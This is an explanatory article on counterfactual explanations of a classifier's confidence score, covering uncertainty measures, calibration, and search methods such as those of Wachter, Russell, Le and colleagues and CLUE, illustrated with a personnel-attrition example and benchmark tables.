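# Counterfactual explanations of a classifier's confidence: how they are made, what they show, and whether they improve understanding and trust

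## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and what is a counterfactual explanation of it?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "will leave" or "will stay" for an employee. Most classifiers also give a confidence score, a number for how sure the model is of its predicted class. A counterfactual explanation of that score describes a small change to the input that would have raised or lowered it. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them. They are fairly new to the field. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) presented one of the early methods.

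*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from personnel management, in which a model predicts with 70% confidence that an employee will leave the company. A manager who finds this suspiciously high asks why the confidence is 70% and not 40%. One answer is that it would have been 40% if the employee's daily pay had been 400 instead of 300. To judge that answer, the manager needs to know what the 70% is a percentage of, which most managers would probably guess wrong.

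### From an employee's record to a confidence score

The model here is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature of the employee's record (age, daily rate and so on) by a weight learned from past records, and adds up the products. The formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then converts the sum s into a number between 0 and 1. P is the model's probability that the employee will leave, and 1 − P is its probability that the employee will stay. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of about 1.73 gives 0.85. A threshold, usually 0.5 when there are two classes, turns the probability into a prediction. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much more complicated calculation, but it also outputs class probabilities that add up to 1.

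A confidence score reduces that list to one number. *Uncertainty Sampling Cheatsheet* (Monarch, 2019) lists four common ways to do this. They come from active learning, where developers ask people to label only the examples on which a model is least certain. Monarch's example is a team with millions of unlabelled images from car cameras and the budget to label 1,000. Because active learning looks for uncertain examples, most of the formulas measure uncertainty, and a high value means low confidence. For the margin, as the table gives it, a high value means high confidence.

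| Measure | Definition | Probabilities 0.85 and 0.15 | Probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 minus the highest probability | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Margin of confidence | highest probability minus the second highest | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Ratio of confidence | second highest probability divided by the highest | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all classes | 0.61 bits | 0.88 bits |

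Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has half. Published numbers are easy to misread because conventions vary. *Federated Continual Learning Goes Online* (2024), a paper on training models across many devices, divides the second-highest probability by the highest, as in the table. If the ratio were inverted, the same case would score 5.7. Monarch recommends rescaling all four measures to run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most uncertain, so a margin of 0.70 becomes 0.30.

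With two classes, the choice of measure doesn't affect how cases are ranked, because all four measures depend only on how far P lies from 0.5. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates entropy, in natural logarithms, as log 2 minus half the squared margin. At a margin of 0.40, this gives 0.613 against an exact value of 0.611. At 0.70 the approximation is less accurate, giving 0.448 against 0.423.

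With three classes, the measures can rank cases differently. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first case is more uncertain by the margin, because its top two probabilities are closer (0.05 apart, against 0.175), but less uncertain by least confidence and by entropy. An explanation of the model's confidence therefore depends on which measure is used.

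Le and colleagues chose the margin. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, defines it for two classes as |2P − 1|. So 70% confidence that an employee will leave means the model gives leaving a probability of 0.85, and 40% confidence means a probability of 0.70. A manager who hears "40% confident that she will leave" could easily conclude that she will probably stay, even though the model rates leaving as more than twice as likely as staying. If confidence were the highest class probability, the manager's question would make no sense for a two-class model that picks the more likely class, because that probability can never fall below 50%.

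### Confidence, correctness and the sources of uncertainty

Le and colleagues introduce the confidence score as the chance that the prediction is correct, but no formula in the table guarantees that. The probabilities come from the model, and only data can show whether they match actual outcomes. A model whose probabilities do match is called calibrated. In *CalArena*, a large benchmark of methods for correcting a model's probabilities, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) explain that when a calibrated two-class model gives cases a probability of 0.8 of belonging to a class, about 80% of them do.

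Suppose the personnel model gives 200 employees a probability of leaving of 0.85. If about 170 of them leave, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 130 leave, it is overconfident, because it is right 65% of the time rather than 85%. If 190 leave, it is underconfident. Even under perfect calibration, a margin of 70% corresponds to being right 85% of the time, so the number in the manager's question understates the model's chance of being correct.

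Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model can distinguish between cases. If 16 of every 100 employees leave, a model that gives every employee a 0.16 probability of leaving is perfectly calibrated, but a manager can't use it to tell who is more likely to leave.

Modern classifiers are often poorly calibrated, as Berta and colleagues note, and they can be overconfident or underconfident. Earlier work on image networks mostly found overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that a newer generation is underconfident on images like those it was trained on. One of these models, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly, with an average gap of 0.094 between its confidence and its accuracy. An older and less accurate Vision Transformer had a gap of 0.038. A simple correction after training cut ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016. But such corrections can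 worsen calibration on unfamiliar data, as the same technique did for another model, EVA, on heavily corrupted images.

Simple models can be overconfident too. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a result that logistic regression, the type of model used in the personnel case, is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

A counterfactual can be true even if the model's scores are badly off. For example, "The score would have been 40% at a daily rate of 400" is true if the model would give that score at that rate, even if the score itself is inaccurate.

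A low score can also arise for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or class overlap in the data. For example, two employees may have identical records, but one leaves because her partner found work in another city. More records of the same kind will not help the model tell such people apart, although a new feature might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the training data contain hardly any part-time employees over sixty, many models would fit the data equally well but give different predictions for the next such employee. More records from that group would narrow these differences.

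Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a coin toss to illustrate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The next toss stays unpredictable however many tosses one has watched, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about how biased the coin is shrinks with more tosses, so it is epistemic.

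The difference matters to practitioners because collecting more data can reduce some kinds of uncertainty, but not the uncertainty of a coin toss. Antorán and colleagues give the example of a data scientist with a model of loan defaults. If the model's uncertainty comes from sparse data on some group of borrowers, the data scientist can reduce it by collecting more data on that group.

A single probability cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. One common approach is to train several models and compare their probabilities. If two models both give an employee a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic. This comparison is impossible with only one logistic regression. Sokol and colleagues also point out that a linear model becomes more certain the farther a case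 lies from the decision boundary, even where it has seen no data. The 70% in the personnel case could therefore describe an employee unlike anyone in the training records, and a reader could not tell this from the number alone.

### The counterfactual and the question behind it

A counterfactual explanation usually describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output in a specified way. A common example is a bank's model that rejected a loan applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars but would have approved the loan if the income had been 45,000. The change has to be small because knowing that a completely different applicant would have been approved does little to explain why this one was rejected.

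Counterfactual explanations answer contrastive questions, which take the form "why this rather than that?". The question "Why 70% and not 40%?" can be answered with a difference that would account for the gap, whereas answering "Why 70%?" would require describing the whole model, with every weight and feature. The relevant answer also depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. A manager who expected 90% would want to know what held the score down, and explaining how to bring it to 40% would not help. Le and colleagues have in mind a sceptic who doubts a high score and wants to see what would have lowered it.

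The answer describes how the model's output would change, which may differ from what would happen in the company. Antorán and colleagues distinguish two uses of the word "counterfactual" in machine learning. Researchers in causal inference make assumptions about how variables affect one another, so changing one variable also changes the variables it affects. Researchers on explanation mostly change the input, run the model again and record the new output, without explicit causal assumptions. Sokol and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that modelling the causal structure behind real data is often infeasible.

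However, the fact that the model would have been less confident at a daily rate of 400 does not mean that paying her 400 would make her more likely to stay. Higher daily rates may go with senior posts in the training data, and people may stay because of the seniority rather than the pay. In that case, the explanation would still be true of the model, but the raise would have no effect.

Feature attribution, a rival form of explanation, gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. From an attribution the manager might learn that daily rate weighed heavily in this prediction, but not how far it would have to change to bring the score to 40%. It might seem that with a logistic regression the manager could work this out from the weights. Le and colleagues observe that even for this supposedly transparent model it is hard to reason about what would raise or lower the confidence,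 and a little arithmetic bears them out. Suppose that the figures in the example are exact and that only the daily rate changes. The model's outputs then follow:

| Daily rate | Probability of leaving | Prediction | Margin of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93 | leave | 86% |
| 300 | 0.85 | leave | 70% |
| 400 | 0.70 | leave | 40% |
| 500 | 0.49 | stay | 2% |
| 600 | 0.28 | stay | 43% |

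The weight on daily rate is the same in every row, but equal changes in daily rate change the confidence by unequal amounts. Past a certain point, the prediction flips and the confidence rises again, because it is now confidence in the opposite prediction.

In the same example, the usual counterfactual explanation would give the nearest point at which the prediction flips, a daily rate of about 496. A confidence counterfactual, short for a counterfactual explanation of the confidence score or uncertainty estimate, gives a point at which the confidence changes. Le and colleagues want the prediction to stay the same, so they require the changed input to fall on the same side of the threshold as the original. Without this requirement, the question "why not 40%?" would have two answers, because the margin is 40% both at a daily rate of 400, where the model predicts that the employee leaves, and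 at about 591, where it predicts that she stays. A manager who doubts the strength of a prediction presumably wants the answer of 400, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

A confidence counterfactual is therefore also a semifactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that leaves the outcome the same. The manager's answer is a semifactual for the predicted class because the model would still have predicted that the employee leaves even if the daily rate had been 400. It is a counterfactual for the score because the confidence would have been 40% instead of 70%.

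Keeping the predicted class fixed is a design choice, and not all researchers make it. Antorán and colleagues look for a nearby input on which the model becomes certain, and in their main experiments they put no weight on keeping the prediction the same.

### What the explanations are supposed to achieve

Counterfactual explanations are meant to help the people who read them, but the terms for the intended benefits are easy to confuse. In this literature, understanding mostly means being able to predict what the model will do. Researchers test it by task prediction, also called forward simulation, in which people see new inputs and predict the model's output. Le and colleagues, for instance, showed participants three employees at a time and asked which employee's prediction the model would be most confident in.

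Trust is an attitude towards the model, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the act of following the model's output. One can occur without the other, as when a clerk with a long queue follows a model they don't trust. Appropriate trust, or calibrated trust, matches the model's actual reliability, so that people accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

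If confidence counterfactuals improve understanding, people who see them should predict the model's behaviour better than people who see only its predictions. Le and colleagues test this directly.

The other is that they make trust more appropriate. Showing this takes more than confirming that study's hypothesis, that people who see the explanations will trust the model more than people who do not. More trust could leave users worse off if the model is overconfident, which the review of calibration metrics gives some reason to expect of a logistic regression. A test of appropriate trust has to compare the predictions people accept with the ones the model gets right.

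## How is a confidence counterfactual computed on tabular data?

Tabular data have a row for each case and a column for each feature, as in a spreadsheet. To compute a confidence counterfactual, a program keeps the trained model unchanged and tries altered versions of one row, looking for the version closest to the original that gets the requested confidence score. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how to measure closeness and in making sure the altered row describes a possible case. If the rows describe employees, for example, the department column must contain a real department.

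### Finding the nearest row with a given score

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote down the formula that later methods build on. They had decisions such as loan refusals in mind, but they defined a counterfactual explanation in terms of scores: it gives the values that some features would need for the model to return a different score. A confidence score fits that definition as it stands. The program looks for the altered row x' that makes this sum as small as possible:

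λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here x is the original row, f(x') is the model's output for the altered row x', and y' is the target output. The squared term grows as the output gets further from the target, and the distance d(x, x') grows as the altered row gets further from the original. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. The program repeatedly solves the problem, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

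An invented logistic regression gives an employee a 0.85 probability of leaving, a margin of confidence of 70%. Her daily rate is 300 dollars and she works ten hours of overtime a week. The weight on daily rate is −0.004 per dollar and the weight on overtime is 0.15 per hour. Pay counts for less here than in the earlier example, where 100 dollars more was enough to lower the confidence to 40%. The manager again asks why the confidence is 70% and not 40%. A margin of 40% means a probability of 0.70, so the weighted sum behind the probability has to fall by about 0.887, from 1.735 to 0.847. Either paying her 222 dollars more a day or cutting her overtime by 5.9 hours a week would lower the confidence to 40%.

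Dollars and hours need a common scale before anyone can say which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x') = Σ |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| / MADᵢ

The MAD of daily rate is the median of the distances between each employee's rate and the median rate. Each change is divided by its feature's MAD, so a change counts as small if the feature varies a lot from person to person. Suppose the MAD is 350 dollars for daily rate and 3 hours for overtime. The pay change is then 222/350 = 0.63 and the overtime change is 5.9/3 = 1.97, so the program chooses pay. The manager learns that the confidence would have been 40% if the daily rate had been 522 dollars instead of 300.

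A poor choice of distance can produce an absurd counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and admission-test score. For each student, they looked for changes that would have led to an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and a test score of 48. An unweighted squared distance, which counts one grade point the same as one test point, gave a counterfactual grade-point average of −1.6. The MAD-weighted distance kept the grade-point average at 3.7 and lowered the test score to 32.4.

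The second answer is also easier to read because it changes only one number. It does so because the program minimises the sum of absolute changes (the L1 distance) rather than squared ones. In the personnel example, changing pay affects the confidence most per unit of distance, so the program puts the whole change into pay. Minimising squared changes would give an answer of 201 dollars more a day together with about half an hour less overtime, and a manager would have trouble making sense of the half hour.

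The example also shows why λ has to rise. If the target is a probability of 0.70 and only the daily rate can change, the best row at λ = 1 is the original, because the penalty for missing the target is smaller than the penalty for any increase in the rate. The confidence falls to 43.5% at λ = 100 and to 40.3% at λ = 1,000, but never quite reaches 40%.

With a neural network, the sum can have several low points, so Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random rows and keep the best result. On a diabetes dataset, they asked what would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5, and the answers they printed scored 0.51. *HyConEx* (2025), which presents a classifier that produces counterfactuals along with its predictions, reports that the Wachter method took about 2,725 seconds on a two-class test set, compared with 0.003 seconds for its own method.

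### Categories and exact targets

The law-school data record race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.9. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the answer closer to the original record. This works for one such feature, but Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, calculates that a home-credit dataset from the scoring company FICO would need about 4 million runs.

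Russell also objects to λ because it has to be large to hit the target closely, and the sum then forms a deep, narrow valley in which the search becomes unstable. Russell instead drops λ, minimises the distance alone, and requires every acceptable row to meet the target.

For the categories, Russell adds conditions that rule out impossible rows. One column in the FICO data holds either the number of months since a borrower's last missed payment or a code such as −7, which can mean that there was no missed payment. Changing code −7 to −8 is not a small step like changing 7 months to 8, because the codes stand for different categories. So Russell splits the column into one part for the number and a separate yes/no column for each code. Exactly one of these possibilities must hold, each yes/no column must be 0 or 1, and the number can vary only if no code applies. Russell calls the region these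 conditions define the "mixed polytope".

A standard mixed-integer programming solver can search this region. It minimises a linear function under linear conditions, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, and can prove that no nearer row exists. This suits logistic regression, because a condition on the probability is also a condition on the weighted sum, which is linear.

Two details of Russell's method matter for confidence scores. First, the altered row must reach or pass the target, because changing a category can make the score jump past it. Second, Russell replaces the MAD with a rescaled standard deviation when weighting yes/no columns, because their MAD is always zero and the weights would require dividing by it. For example, if 30% of employees have a company car, the median is 0 and most employees are at distance 0 from it, so the median distance is also 0.

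Russell's program also gives more than one answer, by forbidding the change that led to the nearest row and searching again. In the personnel example, it would forbid the change to the daily rate and return the 5.9 hours of overtime. Later answers can reveal factors that are missing from the nearest one. For one law student with an above-average prediction, the nearest change was a lower test score, but a later answer showed that the prediction would have been below average if the student had been black.

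Mixed-integer search also works for nonlinear models. In the lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations*, Kurtz (2025) formulates it for a decision tree, which uses yes/no tests to sort cases into groups called leaves and gives each leaf a score. The four leaves in the example have scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The program picks the 0.6 or 0.9 leaf and must satisfy the tests that lead to it. A tree can return only as many different scores as it has leaves, so someone who asked this one for a score of at least 0.75 would get 0.9.

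### Changing the confidence but not the prediction

Le and colleagues adapt Russell's search to the confidence score. Their question has the form "why is the confidence U(x) rather than less than T?", or "more than T?", and their program looks for the altered row x' that minimises

‖x − x'‖₁,w + |U(x') − T|

under two conditions. The new confidence must lie on the requested side of T, so U(x') < T if T is below the original confidence and U(x') > T if T is above it. The predicted class must also stay the same.

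| Symbol | Meaning | Personnel example |
|---|---|---|
| x, x' | the original row and the altered row | daily rate of 300, daily rate of 522 |
| ‖x − x'‖₁,w | the L1 distance, with each change multiplied by a weight w | 0.63 |
| w | 1/MAD of each feature | 1/350 per dollar, 1/3 per hour |
| U(x), U(x') | margin of confidence before and after | 70%, 40% |
| T | the threshold that the user asks about | 40% |
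| k | the predicted class | leave |
| D | the probability at which the prediction changes | 0.5 |

In the personnel example, the two conditions together keep the probability of leaving between 0.50 and 0.70, which corresponds to a weighted sum between 0 and 0.847. The row with a daily rate of 522 is at the upper end of that range. The confidence must be just under 40%, so the exact answer is a fraction of a cent above the calculated rate.

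If the user names no threshold, Le and colleagues set T to the original confidence, and the program looks for any increase or any decrease. This makes sense for categories, where the smallest possible change is a different job or marital status. It is not very informative for numbers. One more dollar a day lowers the classifier's confidence in its prediction for the employee from 70% to 69.9%, and one more cent would also satisfy the condition.

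The 2023 version added the term |U(x') − T|. The 2022 preprint by Le and colleagues minimised only the distance, with the extra condition that the altered row must differ from the original. For continuous features in a logistic regression, the new term does not change the answer. Suppose the threshold is 40% and a raise lowers the confidence to 25%. A smaller raise that lowers it to exactly 40% has a shorter distance and no gap to the threshold, so it is preferred with or without the term.

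With categorical features, however, there may be no change that brings the confidence to just under 40%. Suppose that two changes of job would take the employee below the threshold. One has a distance of 0.90 and brings the confidence down to 5%, and the other has a distance of 1.00 and brings it down to 39%. By distance alone, the program picks the first. Adding the gap between the confidence and the threshold gives totals of 1.25 and 1.01, so it picks the second, which is a much better answer to "why not 40%?". The added term can change the choice only when the distances are fairly close, because confidence can't fall below zero. With a threshold of 40%, the gap therefore adds at most 0.40, and there is no λ to scale it.

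One of Le and colleagues' own examples seems inconsistent with this formula. A model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a married 63-year-old who works 12 hours a week in a service occupation earns less than 50,000 dollars. Their explanation is that the confidence would have been 30.1%, below the threshold of 45%, if the occupation had been manager. But the same table lists a confidence of 42.1% for a skilled specialty, which is also below the threshold and much closer to it. The gap is 2.9 percentage points, against 14.9 for manager.

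The formula selects manager only if the distance to it is at least 0.12 less than the distance to a skilled specialty. This is possible because in Russell's scheme the distance to a category depends on how common it is, but the table gives no distances, so a reader can't check. If every change of occupation had the same distance, the formula would select the skilled specialty. The explanation is true either way, but it gives the impression that the person would need to be a manager to bring the confidence below 45%.

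An example in the preprint suggests that the tables contain more than the result of the search. The model is 91.5% confident that a divorced or widowed 34-year-old earns less than 50,000 dollars. Being married would lower the confidence to 43.6%, below the search's threshold of 50%. The table also shows that never having married would raise it to 94.4%. A search for lower confidence would not return that result, but it helps a reader see how the model treats marital status.

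### Targets on the other side of the boundary

Le and colleagues stop at the decision boundary, but a rejected applicant may want to know what would take them well past it. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case. An applicant who changes just enough to reach a 0.52 probability of approval could be rejected again because of a small error in the data, and a lender might require 0.80. The method therefore finds the counterfactual x' closest to the original input that satisfies |M(x') − τ| ≤ ε, where M is the probability of the favourable class, τ is the target the user sets and ε is the permitted error.

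The same invented employee can illustrate all of these targets, with only her daily rate changing:

| Target confidence | Prediction | Probability of leaving | Daily rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | leave | 0.80 | 387 | 0.25 |
| 40% | leave | 0.70 | 522 | 0.63 |
| 20% | leave | 0.60 | 632 | 0.95 |
| 0% | decision boundary | 0.50 | 734 | 1.24 |
| 40% | stay | 0.30 | 945 | 1.84 |

The method of Le and colleagues covers the first three rows. An ordinary counterfactual explanation of the prediction covers the fourth, and the last is the kind of target Abeyrathna and colleagues have in mind. They describe their formula as the first to treat confidence as a user-specified constraint. That claim is too strong, since the 2022 preprint already let the user set a threshold, though only within the predicted class.

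Their permitted error is a problem for categorical features. In the marital-status example, the target was 50% and the only status that lowered the confidence brought it to 43.6%. A method that required the confidence to be within five percentage points of the target would find no answer, while the one-sided condition accepts this one. However, Abeyrathna and colleagues search with Bayesian optimisation, which doesn't depend on a linear formula because it only needs to query the model and use earlier results to choose the next row to try.

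### Drawing the confidence as a graph

A search returns one or a few rows. Le and colleagues also offer a graph as an explanation, showing how the confidence changes as one feature varies and the rest of the row stays the same. For a categorical feature, the graph has a point for each possible value. For a numeric feature, the program records the confidence at fixed steps from the lowest value to the highest.

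The idea comes from individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* to examine models that are too complicated to read. An older method, the partial dependence plot, varies one feature for all the cases in a dataset and draws the average prediction, which can hide differences between cases. ICE plots draw a separate curve for each case. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a feature raised the outcome for about half of the cases and lowered it for the others. The average curve was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect, but some of the individual curves clearly rose and others fell.

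An ICE curve usually shows a prediction or a probability. Le and colleagues plot the confidence score instead, for the one case they are explaining. For the invented employee, the curve starts at 70% for a daily rate of 300 and falls to 44% at 500 and 7% at 700. It reaches zero at about 734, where the prediction changes to "stay", then rises to 13% at 800. The search requires the predicted class to stay the same, but the definition of the curve does not. Since each graph's title names a single prediction, a designer would have to cut the curve off at the boundary or mark where the prediction changes.

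Even in a model this simple, the curve applies to only one employee. A raise of 100 dollars lowers the model's confidence in its prediction for her by about 12 percentage points, but by only about 2 for a colleague predicted to leave with 95% confidence. For an employee predicted to stay, a raise increases the confidence.

The graph shows at a glance where the confidence is highest and lowest and whether it rises or falls, which a table with two alternatives may not. But a table can change several features at once, which helps when no single feature is enough. Suppose another employee has the same daily rate but works only five hours of overtime, the classifier's confidence is again 70%, and the company pays nobody more than 450 dollars a day. The confidence gets no lower than 51% on the graph for pay, and no lower than 46% on the graph for overtime, even with no overtime at all. Neither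 graph reaches 40%, but a daily rate of 450 dollars together with 1.9 fewer hours of overtime does, and a single column of a table can show both changes.

Both forms can include rows unlike any real case. If a graph varies years of service from 0 to 40 for a 25-year-old, the model will return a confidence score for every value, including the impossible ones above 25. Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's actual value with a dot on its curve, so a reader can at least see how far the rest of the curve is from the observed value.

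### Confidence as nearness to the decision boundary

With two classes, the margin rises whenever p, the probability of the predicted class, rises, as long as the prediction stays the same. Any target for the confidence score can therefore be restated as a target for the probability. The original formula of Wachter and colleagues, with a target probability of 0.70, would lead to nearly the same daily rate of 522. Earlier methods could thus already target the quantity that Le and colleagues explain, but Le and colleagues add the question, the condition on the class and a proper treatment of categories.

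In a logistic regression, p depends only on the weighted sum s, and the margin is U = tanh(|s|/2), which starts at zero and levels off towards 1. The size of s is proportional to the distance between the row and the decision boundary. A confidence counterfactual for this kind of model therefore shows how near the case is to getting the other prediction, and which feature would move it nearer or farther away with the smallest change.

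With three or more classes, the probability of the predicted class no longer determines the margin, because the margin also depends on the runner-up's probability. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give a margin of 5%. If a change to the input moves 0.20 from the second class to the third, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the margin rises to 25% even though the predicted class's probability hasn't changed.

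## How are they computed for neural networks and images?

The search used for tabular data could also run on images, since an image is stored as a list of numbers, one for each pixel. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard dataset for image classifiers, has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. But the nearest image with a higher confidence score is usually a poor explanation, because it looks almost the same as the original, perhaps with some faint speckles, and comparing the two does not show why the classifier was uncertain.

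Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in confidence. Suppose a two-class logistic regression has a weight for each of an image's 784 pixels, and the average size of a weight is 0.3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the model gives the image a probability of 0.5. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the weighted sum by 784 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 2.35 and the probability to 0.91. The margin of confidence rises from 0 to 83%, but nobody could see the difference in the image. In a table with three features and weights of the same average size, the same change would add only 0.009 to the sum.

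An adversarial example is an input with a tiny alteration that changes the predicted class. Antorán and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates are vulnerable to the same kind of alteration. They took an image of a digit that a neural network was uncertain about and changed its pixels in the direction that lowers the uncertainty fastest. The network became certain, but the new image looked noisy, and some of the changes fell on pixels that are black in every digit.

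Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, measured how unrealistic such images are. They used 600 pictures of German speed-limit signs that a classifier gave a low score, mostly because the pictures were noisy, pixelated or badly lit. A search over pixels raised the score above the required level in 98% of cases. They compared the results with real signs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. The degraded originals had an FID of 29.8 and the counterfactuals 83.6, so the search made the pictures less realistic.

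### CLUE: searching among plausible images

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method by Antorán and colleagues, searches only among images that a second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), can generate. The VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (20 for MNIST), and its decoder turns such a list back into an image. The possible lists make up the latent space. Because the VAE has learned from real digits, a small move in latent space tends to change the shape of a stroke, and the decoder cannot easily produce scattered speckles.

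In their main experiments, Antorán and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network as the classifier. Such a network has a probability distribution over the sets of weights that fit the training data, rather than the single set of an ordinary network. For MNIST, they approximated this distribution with 300 saved sets, averaged the class probabilities from all 300, and took the entropy of the average as the uncertainty. CLUE also works with an ordinary network, but then it can explain only aleatoric uncertainty.

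The search for one uncertain image x₀ has six steps:

1. Encode x₀ as a list of numbers z.
2. Decode z into an image x.
3. Run the classifier on x and compute the entropy H(x).
4. Add a penalty for the distance between x and x₀.
5. Work out how the total depends on each number in z, and move z a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the total has almost stopped falling, then decode the final z.

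Step 5 follows the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder, so the program needs access to the inside of the classifier. In the experiments it took at most 35 steps. The total is

L(z) = H(x) + λx‖x − x₀‖₁ + λy d(f(x), f(x₀))

where f(x) and f(x₀) are the classifier's outputs for the new and the original image. For a classifier, d is the cross-entropy, which here penalises a change in the prediction.

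The weight λx sets how much the search may change the input for a given gain in certainty. Antorán and colleagues chose it for each dataset so that the entropy and distance terms had similar sizes. For MNIST, it was about 0.032 per pixel. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning 31 black pixels white is worthwhile only if it lowers the entropy by about one unit or more.

The weight λy controls how strongly the search favours keeping the original prediction. When it is zero, as in the main experiments, a digit classified uncertainly as a 4 can become one classified confidently as a 9. With a higher λy, fewer predictions changed, but more of the uncertainty generally remained. On MNIST, with λy at about 0.7, the classifier also made fewer errors on the counterfactuals than on the original digits.

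Unlike the formula of Le and colleagues, the CLUE objective contains no threshold, so a user can't ask why the confidence is 70% and not 40%. The search only moves towards greater certainty, as far as the distance penalty allows.

CLUE displays the result for an image by subtracting the original from the counterfactual and squaring the differences while keeping their signs, which makes large changes stand out. The picture shows where to add ink and where to remove it. LIME and SHAP, two popular feature-attribution methods, can't show where to add ink. With an all-black reference image, for instance, SHAP gives no score to a black pixel, even if the digit is ambiguous because a stroke is missing there.

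For tabular data, CLUE highlights every changed category, but highlights a changed number only if it moved by at least 15 percentile points. This hides small errors that the VAE introduces. It can also hide small changes that helped lower the uncertainty, so a reader who copied only the highlighted changes might not get the same score.

### How CLUE compares with simpler methods

Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with two other ways of finding a more certain input. The first comes from uncertainty sensitivity analysis, which Depeweg and colleagues proposed in 2017. That method measures how steeply the uncertainty changes with each feature and averages the absolute slopes over a test set, which gives one importance score per feature. To get a counterfactual for a single case, Antorán and colleagues took one step against the slope:

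x' = x₀ − η∇H(x₀)

Here η is the step length. This is the pixel search that produced the noisy digit. It also treats the slope at the original input as constant over the whole step, which is wrong even for the logistic regression in the personnel example.

The second baseline, U-FIDO, adapts a method for explaining predictions. It replaces some features with values that a generative model predicts from the remaining ones. For an employee with an unusual combination of age, job and pay, it might replace the pay with a typical value for someone of that age in that job. It learns a probability of replacing each feature, aiming to lower the uncertainty with few replacements. The two published formulas are inconsistent about whether a 1 in the feature mask means "keep" or "replace", but the intention is clear from the description.

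A fair comparison requires checking whether a counterfactual is really less ambiguous or only exploits a quirk of the classifier. This can't be checked with real data because the true probability of each label is unknown. Antorán and colleagues therefore trained a generative model on a real dataset and treated it as the true source of the data. They drew artificial examples from it, trained the classifier and CLUE's VAE on those, and generated counterfactuals for further artificial examples. Because the source model gives the true probabilities for any input, they could compute how much ambiguity each counterfactual had removed.

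This works for aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty is a property of the classifier and has no true value in the source. They therefore measured it indirectly, by how much the classifier's error fell from the original to the counterfactual.

Each method has a setting that trades the reduction in uncertainty against the size of the change. Trying many settings gives a curve, and the best compromise is the point on the curve nearest to the ideal of a large reduction and no change, which they call the knee-point. Its distance from the ideal is the method's score, with 0 as the best and 1 as the worst:

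| Dataset (number of features) | Uncertainty | Gradient step | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, law students' grades (4) | epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| LSAT | aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| COMPAS, reoffending (7) | epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS | aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine quality (11) | epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Wine quality | aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
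| Credit default (23) | epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Credit default | aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| MNIST digits (784) | epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| MNIST digits | aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

CLUE has the best score in four rows and ties in one. U-FIDO also wins four, including both LSAT rows. U-FIDO can leave a feature exactly as it was, which is an advantage when there are only four features. CLUE's clearest win is on images, where it beats both baselines on both kinds of uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues suspect that searching in latent space makes CLUE less sensitive to the number of features.

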